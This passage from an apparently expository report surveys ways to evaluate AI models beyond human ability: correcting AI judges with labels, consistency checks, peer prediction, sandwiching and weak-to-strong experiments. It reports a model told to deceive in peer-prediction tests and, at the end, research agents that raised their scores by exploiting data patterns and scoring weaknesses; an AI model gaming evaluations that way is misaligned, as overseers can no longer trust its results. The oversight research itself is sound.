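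Consistency can be a first test of a judge, and it requires no human labels. Feng and colleagues found that, across thirteen models, a judge's consistency had a rank correlation of 0.80 with its accuracy on one human-labeled test and 0.89 on another. These correlations are high enough to discard the worst candidate judges, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but useless as a judge of quality.

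### Correcting a judge with trusted labels

An evaluator who has a small set of trusted labels can use them to correct the judge's average score. The judge scores a large sample of outputs, while careful experts and the judge both score a small random sample. The corrected estimate is

judge's average on the large sample + average of (label − judge's score) on the small sample

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 2,000 outputs. On another 200 outputs, the judge passes 72%, but experts find only 60% good. The judge's pass rate is 12 points too high on this smaller sample, so the corrected estimate of the share of good outputs among the 2,000 is 58%.

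To work out the standard error, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge was wrong in each direction. If it wrongly passed 16% of the 200 and wrongly failed 4%, the variance of the correction for a single output is 0.16 + 0.04 − 0.12², or 0.186. The standard error is then

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 + 0.186 / 200) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. The 200 labels alone would give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The judge's 2,000 verdicts were therefore worth about as much as 30 extra labels.

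A weighted average of the two estimates is more precise. The best weights are about 58% for the corrected estimate and 42% for the labels alone, which give a standard error of 2.9 points, the same precision as about 290 labels. Dorner and colleagues show that with the best weights, adding the judge never makes the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weights from the same data, so this isn't quite guaranteed in a small sample.

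The correction has to be calculated separately for each model and for the demonstrator. Suppose the same judge passes 65% of the demonstrator's outputs but overstates their true pass rate by only 2 points, perhaps because the outputs are less polished. The demonstrator's corrected score is then 63%, against 58% for the model, even though the model's raw score was 5 points higher.

The labels also have to be correct. If the experts share the demonstrator's misconceptions, the method will correct the judge towards those misconceptions, and the small standard error will make the result look more certain than it is.

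### The factor-of-two limit

More verdicts from the judge can't make up for a shortage of labels. Write ρ for the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. However many outputs the judge scores, the labels can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their actual number. In the example ρ² is 0.34, so 200 labels could never be worth more than about 300.

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts on the model's outputs are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the outputs themselves are. An evaluator using such a judge would still need at least half as many labels as without it.

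It makes several assumptions:

- Labels and verdicts are both simply pass or fail.
- The evaluator picks the outputs to label at random.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions.
- The evaluator doesn't use the content of the questions to predict where the judge will go wrong.

The proof first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard result in statistics that gives the minimum variance for any unbiased estimate. The weighted average already reaches that minimum, so no other unbiased method can achieve a lower variance with the same data. Dorner and colleagues then work out the highest correlation possible for a judge that is no more accurate than the model.

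An example shows why the correlation can't be higher. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good and the judge's verdicts are correct 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge fails all the bad answers, which are 10% of the total, and its mistakes are all good answers that it also fails, another 10%. Half of the answers it fails are therefore good, and the evaluator can't tell which half without labels. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the labels are worth at most 1.8 times their number. That multiple rises towards 2 as the model and the judge both approach perfection.

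The theorem doesn't apply to the judge in the earlier example, because that judge was right on 80% of the outputs while only 60% of the outputs were good. A more general version covers better judges. If a judge makes a fraction *f* as many mistakes as the model, the labels can be worth at most 2/*f* times their number. For the judge in the example, *f* is one half and the limit is 4, but the labels were actually worth only 1.5 times their number, and most judges are also well below their limits.

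The limit is much tighter if the judge answers two-option questions itself and the model is right wherever the judge is right. The labels are then worth at most 1.125 times as many labels. This case resembles a model that has learned everything its demonstrator knows and is scored by a judge about as good as the demonstrator.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated how many labels an AI judge could save when evaluating real models from 2024. On MMLU, the judge less than doubled the effective number of labels, and often added much less, in every case but one. The exception was when the leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain sometimes came close to a factor of two. Letting the judge report its confidence instead of a plain pass or fail helped somewhat, but didn't lift the gain above two for models near the judge's level. These models are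 old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models the evaluator uses.

An evaluator can avoid the limit if judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that couldn't have solved a difficult equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. Such a judge can be right far more often than the model, so *f* is small. The theorem also applies to human judges, such as crowd workers, if they are less accurate than the model whose work they rate.

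### Bounding the judge's error rates

The theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so a method that accepts a little bias might do better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. It jointly estimates how often the model fails, how often the judge catches a failure, and how often the judge raises a false alarm. The method uses the labelled sample to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates, and considers only values within these ranges. This makes the estimate steadier when labels are scarce, but biased if a true rate lies outside its range.

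In the example with 200 labels and 2,000 further verdicts, the paper's theory implies that the labels would be worth 4.4 times their number if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly. The limit of two exists because the evaluator has to learn those rates from the same labels. Rates carried over from an earlier model may be wrong for a new one, which may make different mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting. Scoring more outputs with the judge would not remove the resulting bias. The false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. If 5% of outputs are failures, an error in the false-alarm rate biases the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the rate of catching failures.

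Shen and colleagues tested the method on classifying toxic comments and detecting unsafe answers. Its mean squared error (the variance plus the squared bias) was up to about 9% lower than that of the best unbiased methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. An unbiased method would need about 10% more labels to reduce its error by 9%, and about 43% more to reduce it by 30%.

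These are useful savings on top of the ordinary correction, but the experiments don't test the case the theorem describes. In the main experiments, the judges had about 10 to 16 times as many parameters as the models they judged. An evaluator whose model may be better than any available judge should still plan to collect at least half the labels they would need without a judge.

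## Checking consistency and agreement when there are no labels

Correcting a judge's score requires trusted labels, and for some questions nobody can supply them. An evaluator can still test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without first getting through the group stage.

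*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* generalizes this idea. A consistency check pairs a relation P between inputs with a relation Q that the true answers must satisfy whenever the inputs satisfy P. In the football example, P is "the first event can't happen without the second" and Q is "the second probability is at least as high as the first". The evaluator runs the model on inputs that satisfy P and looks for answers that violate Q. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, without showing which.

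Inconsistent answers prove that a model has made an error only if the consistency rule holds for the questions being compared. Two questions that look like paraphrases may describe slightly different events, in which case different answers don't contradict each other. The researchers therefore checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand.

### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any person. People can see that Leela wins its games, but they usually can't tell whether it has judged a single position correctly. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers checked four rules:

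- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the rating.
- **Recommended moves.** The rating should stay about the same after the move that Leela considers best.
- **Mirroring.** Swapping White's and Black's set-ups gives the same position with the colours reversed, so the rating should be the same.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.

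The first three checks used positions from a database of real games, and the last used random positions without pawns. The table shows how often Leela's ratings differed by more than each of two thresholds. A gap of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points in a player's expected score.

| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
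| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Leela probably failed the board-transformation check most often partly because the researchers recorded the largest gap among several versions of each position, which gave it more chances to fail.

Large gaps are rare, but some reflect serious mistakes. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

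More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Raising the number of positions it examined per evaluation eightfold, to 3,200, cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, so each doubling removed roughly 30% to 45% of the remaining failures.

Evaluators can find more failures by searching for them than by testing random positions. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the positions with the largest gaps so far. With Leela examining 1,600 positions per evaluation, 0.2% to 0.5% of the algorithm's positions had a gap above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random ones. A failure rate therefore depends on the search, and two models' rates are comparable only if the search was the same. Even then, the more consistent model may not be the better one. The researchers also found failures in Stockfish, and they conclude that among superhuman models with different designs,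 stronger models aren't necessarily more consistent.

### Early tests on forecasts and bail

In 2023, the same researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. On a harder check of whether conditional probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule, GPT-4 had large violations in 58.8% of cases. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced the violations on the first check from 10.9% to 2.9%, but it didn't improve the results on reworded questions or Bayes' rule.

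Bail records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. To test GPT-3.5 on bail decisions, the researchers gave it the details of 1,560 real suspects, along with ten altered versions of each in which the criminal record was clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. People who disagree about whether a suspect should get bail can still agree that an extra felony is no reason to grant it.

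### Inconsistency as a trader's profit

Violations of different rules are hard to add up, because one might be a gap between probabilities and another a forecast that falls when it should rise. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) converts each violation into the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that Trump will win an election and 0.7 that someone else will. A trader can sell a $1 bet on each outcome at those prices, collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whoever wins.

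The full measure, called the arbitrage metric, uses a market in which prices move as the trader bets. Moving an event's price from *p* to *p*′ earns log(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and log((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The inconsistency is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of *p* and its opposite a probability of *q*, this is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

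which is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.7, the trader's best strategy is to move the prices to about 0.40 and 0.60, which earns 0.04 whoever wins.

The logarithm gives more weight to contradictions when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the profit is 0.01 on the first pair and 0.06 on the second. The larger profit is reasonable because the second forecaster has in effect given the same outcome both an 11% chance and a 1% chance.

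### How well consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasts by language models from 2024. The questions came from prediction sites and news articles. The researchers already had the outcomes, which were not available to the models. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the Brier score, for which lower is better. A positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to make larger errors. For comparison, the last row uses the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

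| Measure | Prediction sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A second way of scoring violations, based on a statistical test, gave higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all the checks together.

These results are encouraging but imprecise. The first column is based on 14 combinations of model and prompt, so the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The 0.92 is the highest of ten results, so it is likely an overestimate. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

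A forecaster can pass some consistency checks without knowing anything. One that answers 0.5 to every question and its negation perfectly passes the check that the two probabilities sum to 1, but it fails the check on conditional probabilities. A candidate's chance of being nominated, multiplied by their chance of winning if nominated, must equal their chance of doing both, and 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. This may help explain why the conditional check tracked accuracy better.

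A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. For example, a forecaster who was certain of one detailed but false account of the future would never contradict themselves but would have a terrible Brier score.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced GPT-4o-mini's probabilities with the prices that a trader exploiting their inconsistencies would have moved them to. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks, and they didn't reliably become more accurate. If developers train a model to pass certain checks, an evaluator should therefore use different ones.

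Consistency can also separate weak models from strong ones while failing to rank the strong ones. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, had 24 models judge pairs of answers written by other models. They measured how consistently each judge preferred the same model across repeated comparisons of the same two models. This consistency correlated at 0.91 with the judges' own Elo ratings from human votes, but at only 0.12 among the strongest group of judges. That group was small, so the 0.12 is uncertain, but it matters here because an evaluator whose model may have surpassed people will usually be comparing strong models.

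### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If models make their mistakes independently, how often they agree can reveal how accurate each one is. Two models answering yes-or-no questions agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂,

agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

With three classifiers, there are three pairs, and so three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two equations that contain *p*₁ and dividing by the third gives

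(2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so *p*₁ is 90%. The same steps give 80% for classifier 2 and 70% for classifier 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the evaluator also has to assume that the classifiers are right more often than not.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) traces this approach to 1979, when Dawid and Skene studied how to grade doctors without knowing the correct answers to their cases.

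Imitators trained on the same demonstrations violate the independence assumption because they learn the same mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator is right 80% of the time. One imitator matches the demonstrator on 90% of questions and another on 80%, and both differ from the demonstrator at random, so they are right 74% and 68% of the time. A third model has surpassed the demonstrator and is always right.

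The imitators agree with each other on 74% of questions, and the perfect model agrees with them on 74% and 68%. From these figures, the equations give accuracies of 90% and 80% for the imitators and 80% for the perfect model:

| Model | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First imitator | 74% | 90% |
| Second imitator | 68% | 80% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 80% |

Each estimate equals the rate at which that model matches the demonstrator. The evaluator has therefore measured demonstration accuracy instead of true accuracy, which ranks the perfect model below an imitator that is wrong on a quarter of the questions. Adding a third imitator of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because its agreement rates would fit the same equations.

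### Peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a method that researchers developed to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Several participant models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer (the target), then reads another participant's answer (the source) and estimates again. The source's score is

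log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 20%, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the estimate falls to 5%, the source loses the same amount. Participants take turns as source and target, and each one's score is the total from its turns as source. The answers include written reasoning, so the expert predicts much more than a final choice.

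This rewards truthfulness because a participant's real answer contains information about the question, which helps predict what the others are likely to write. Distorting the answer can't add to that information and may reduce it, so a participant can't expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The basic proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second proof shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

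In these proofs, a participant is honest if it reports its own answer, even when that answer is wrong. An imitator that repeats a misconception it learned from its demonstrator therefore counts as honest. Its answer also helps the expert predict the answers of other models that learned the same misconception, so the method can reward a shared mistake.

Qiu and colleagues tested how well the scores tracked whether answers were correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They also had the expert models grade the answers directly, as ordinary AI judges. The table shows how each score correlated with correctness.

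| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better with small experts. With the largest expert, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The 7-billion-parameter judge did better than any version of peer prediction. All the correlations are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.50 overall. It reached 0.80 in mathematics but was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

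Peer prediction did better at detecting deception. In one test, the researchers ran two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and told one to deceive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions. AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source therefore lowers its own score more. The pattern has exceptions, such as a 3-billion-parameter expert that gave the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model the higher score on only 44% of questions.

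The method can also fail when too many participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four participants were deceptive. Imitators that share a misconception could cause a similar failure even if none of them were deceptive.

### What disagreement alone can rule out

Corrada-Emmanuel asks what an evaluator can prove without assuming independent mistakes or honest participants. When two experts give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is right no more than 85% of the time. A developer who requires every expert to be right 90% of the time then knows that at least one falls short, but not which one.

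The same test works on human experts. Those who compared chatbot answers for MT-Bench agreed about 80% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer, two experts who agreed that often can't both have been more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should report how accurate the experts could have been.

Counting how often a classifier gives each answer rules out many possible results but gives little information about accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels four of ten items "a" and six "b". Before seeing these labels, an evaluator has to consider 286 combinations of how many items are really "a" and how many of each type the classifier got right. The label counts leave 35, ranging from all ten answers being right to all ten being wrong.

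If two experts agree on every question, the logic rules out nothing about their accuracy. It can never show that they share a mistake.

### Consistent wrong answers

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are in finance. The study used 200 questions from each of four datasets, three based on professional qualifications and one on calculations from financial tables. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question and up to ten sets of three altered versions, such as rewordings, translations and versions with reordered answer options. The researchers gave each set a consistency score from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as consistent.

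The models' answers were consistent in 60% of the cases where they were wrong. This sounds damning, but about 90% of all the sets were consistent. If consistency had carried no information, about 90% of the errors would have been in consistent sets too. The paper's counts give these error rates:

| Sets of answers | Total | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
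| Inconsistent | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Answers in inconsistent sets were almost six times as likely to be wrong as those in consistent sets. Keeping only answers from consistent sets would cut the error rate by a third, but most of the errors would remain.

Requiring perfect consistency would remove only about 4% of the consistent errors, largely because of the scoring formula. A three-to-one split among four multiple-choice answers scores just 0.59, so all four must already match to reach 0.8. Zhang and colleagues also report that 78% of the consistent errors were identical wrong answers in every version. The 78% figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, as is the appendix's figure of zero for versions with irrelevant text added.

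Comparing the two models didn't solve the problem, because they shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as expected if they failed independently. Some overlap is expected because some questions are harder than others, and a few of the shared "errors" could be mistakes in the answer key. The study also covers only one field and two models, and its 23,170 sets come from 800 questions, so a single persistent mistake can count many times.

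Imitators that answer at a low temperature are particularly at risk of making consistent mistakes. When most demonstrators make the same mistake on a question, lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent but less accurate.

More consistent models can make more mistakes of certain kinds. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something to a specification, such as a question whose answer is "none of the above", and then judge or answer what they had produced. The more self-consistent models also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark scores. This correlation across ten models in one medical setting doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to choose a medical model by its consistency.

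### Using the results

A violation of a sound logical rule proves that the model has made an error, so it is worth investigating even in a model that beats every person. Passing a check is much weaker evidence of correctness. In the finance study, an answer had a 91% chance of being right overall, compared with 94% if it was consistent and 66% if it was inconsistent.

At these rates, reviewers who checked every inconsistent set would review about a tenth of the total and find 40% of the errors. To estimate how many errors remain, they would also have to check a random sample of the consistent answers against a source of truth that doesn't share the demonstrator's mistakes.

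## Testing a replacement signal before relying on it

Before relying on a signal such as an AI judge's score, an evaluator can try it on tasks with known answers. The evaluator hides the answers, ranks several models by the signal, and then checks the ranking against the answers. For example, club players could compare chess models' moves in positions that a strong engine has already analysed. The test will make the signal look better than it is if the players have seen the engine's analysis, or if an AI judge learned the answers in training.

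*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) tested a signal this way. Specialists who don't know the right answer can often still rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model's wrong answers will match the ruled-out option about a third of the time, so a model that chooses that option on 10% of questions is wrong on about 30%. The researchers checked their estimates on popular benchmarks with known answers and concluded that they could measure performance without those answers. But if the ruled-out options come from the answer key, the test checks only the arithmetic, and doesn't measure how often specialists rule out the right answer by mistake.

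### Sandwiching

When people are part of the signal, the test should put them in the position they will be in later, supervising a model that knows more than they do. Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then check the work and compare it with what the model produces under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts' work falls short, the researchers revise the method and repeat the test.

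Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using answer keys instead of experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, and another answered questions about 5,000-word stories under a five-minute limit. Both could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

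People working with an unreliable model can therefore sometimes give better answers than either could alone. But the experiment was small, with 100 questions and five participants per task. The researchers also excluded one person from each group because that person had beaten the model unaided and so didn't count as a non-expert.

More elaborate methods may not help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) followed up this work in several fields where participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. None of the protocols it tested beat open conversation with the model. One of its two studies gave participants AI-written research guidelines, many of which experts judged unhelpful. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software, with users who can make only a general request and can't reliably check the program they get. It compares the model's results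 under their supervision with its results under an expert's.

Leike (2023) points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that sandwiching works only where the evaluator has experts to trust. He recommends planting flaws instead. A person or an AI adds a subtle mistake to a real answer. Each rater then sees either the original or the altered answer, chosen at random, and looks for the mistake with or without the assistance being tested. The evaluator knows the altered answer is worse even if nobody knows how good the original was.

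A member of Leike's audience objected that raters might notice the editing rather than the flaw. Adding harmless edits to some of the originals would help show which one they noticed. The test also shows only whether raters can recognise a worse answer, but evaluating a model that may have surpassed its demonstrator requires raters who can recognise a better one.

### Weak-to-strong experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human demonstrator with a small model, so that they could know the truth throughout:

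1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers.
2. They had it label new examples and trained a larger model, the student, to reproduce those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to estimate the best result the student could achieve. This is the ceiling.

The student is an imitator, and the weak supervisor is its demonstrator. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

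PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse than the supervisor has a negative PGR.

PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, one extra point for the student adds 5 points to the PGR. If the supervisor is at 78%, the same point adds 50. An evaluator should therefore report the supervisor, student and ceiling scores as well as the ratio.

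The 2023 results varied widely by task. Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. In chess, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. For predicting people's preferences, it was usually about 10%.

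PGR measures the quality of a student rather than of a signal. To test a signal, an evaluator can use it to choose among several students and then compare the chosen student with the best one. Burns and colleagues in effect tested accuracy against demonstrations this way, with weak labels serving as the demonstrations. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student best matched the weak labels gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping when it best matched the correct labels. The true difference is probably slightly smaller, because the highest of many noisy test scores is partly luck.

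*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Under those assumptions, more disagreement guarantees a larger improvement, even though each disagreement lowers the student's accuracy against the demonstrations. But an evaluator who doesn't know the correct answers can't easily tell whether the assumptions hold.

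### Results from 2025 and 2026

Students can do worse than their supervisors when the supervisors label unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained weak image classifiers on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. A radiologist reading scans from a new machine may also be labeling unfamiliar data.

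The researchers' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the student. It starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even without information about their accuracy, and it beat the best alternative by 33% to 57% depending on the task. I still worry about mistakes that all the supervisors share, because those would be among the first labels the student learns from.

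A method's success can also depend on the supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested Burns and colleagues' confidence method on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with a 14-billion-parameter student. The PGR was 33% with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor but −11% with GPT-2. Their own method replaces the weak label with the student's answer when a classifier predicts that the student can answer the question correctly. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, it recovered 65% of the gap on science questions, 35% on commonsense reading questions and 15% on BoolQ.

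*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) makes the strongest claim. They trained a small network to predict, from the weak teacher's internal activations, whether each of its labels is correct. The student then learns only from the labels predicted most likely to be correct. They call the result near-lossless when it doesn't differ significantly from training on the same number of true labels. Across general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, the filtered labels matched or beat true labels in 13 of 20 comparisons.

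The paper measures recovery from the untrained student's score, while PGR starts from the weak teacher's, so the two percentages aren't comparable. In chess, the untrained students solved no puzzles in the required format. One student, OLMo2-13B, reached 41.5% after training on filtered labels and 54.5% after training on true ones, which is 76% recovery by the paper's measure. Its teacher already solved 28.5%, so the PGR is only 50%. On general knowledge, the paper's measure is stricter than PGR, because the largest student would have had a PGR of 78% before any training.

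In some chess comparisons, students did better with filtered labels than with true ones. The largest student scored 44.1% with filtered labels and 39.9% with true labels. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, so nearly all of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected. The "ceiling" in these experiments is therefore the result of one way of training on true labels, and a student can exceed it.

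Results can also depend on how much general training the student had beforehand. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from two families of language models. Only students from later checkpoints surpassed their supervisors. In the paper's mathematical model, the student improves at first and then stops at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

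All of these methods use some true labels. Burns et al. and Jeon et al. need them to train the weak supervisors, though a human demonstrator could replace those supervisors. Lang et al. need them to train their classifier, but can take them from other datasets. Uzunoğlu et al. need them from the same kind of task, since a trust function trained on multiple-choice questions works less well on chess. PGR requires true labels to train the ceiling model and to score all three models, so nobody can calculate it on a task where the truth is unknown.

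### Four checks on a signal

A signal should correctly rank the models that the evaluator is choosing between. Almost any signal can distinguish a broken model from a good one, so a test that includes many weak models can produce a high correlation even if the signal is little help in the final choice. The following invented numbers show the true quality of eight models that write summaries, along with two signals. The demonstrator's true quality is 75%.

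| Model | True quality | AI judge's score | Fact-check score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 44 | 57 |
| C | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| D | 60 | 61 | 51 |
| E | 70 | 68 | 66 |
| F | 78 | 82 | 75 |
| G | 84 | 79 | 83 |
| H | 90 | 74 | 89 |

The AI judge's scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 with true quality, compared with 0.76 for the fact check. But the judge ranks F, G and H, the only models better than the demonstrator, in reverse order. The fact check ranks the best models correctly but puts the weak ones in the wrong order. An evaluator could use the judge to discard A to D and the fact check to choose among the rest.

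Tests with few models need caution because a signal can rank them correctly by chance. A random ordering of three models is right one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five models.

Selection regret measures how much performance is lost when a signal picks the wrong candidate. The judge ranks F first instead of H, so its regret is 90 − 78, or 12 points. The fact check has zero regret. Choosing at random among F, G and H would give an average regret of 6 points, so the judge does worse than chance on these three. As with the robot models ranked by action error, a signal can have a respectable overall correlation with performance and still pick a much worse candidate. A single regret of zero may be luck, so the evaluator should repeat the test on several tasks and sets of candidates and report both the average and the worst result.

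A signal also has to work above the demonstrator's level. To test this, the evaluator can deliberately choose weak demonstrators. In chess, players rated 1000 could supply both the demonstrations and the preferences used to train a judge. The judge would rank models rated from 800 to 2000, and the evaluator would check its ranking against a strong engine's. If the judge ranks models correctly up to 1300 and at random beyond that, the evaluator can't use it to compare models that are much better than those players.

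The last check is whether the signal still tracks true quality when developers optimise for it. Developers who train against a learned reward risk overoptimisation, but even choosing the best of many checkpoints applies some optimisation pressure. The evaluator should therefore apply as much pressure in the test as developers will later, and measure true quality as the pressure increases.

An experiment with AI agents shows how hard it can be to protect a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to find better weak-to-strong methods. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents reached 97% after five further days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents' work cost about $18,000.

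The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some raised their scores by exploiting patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring. The researchers hadn't anticipated any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

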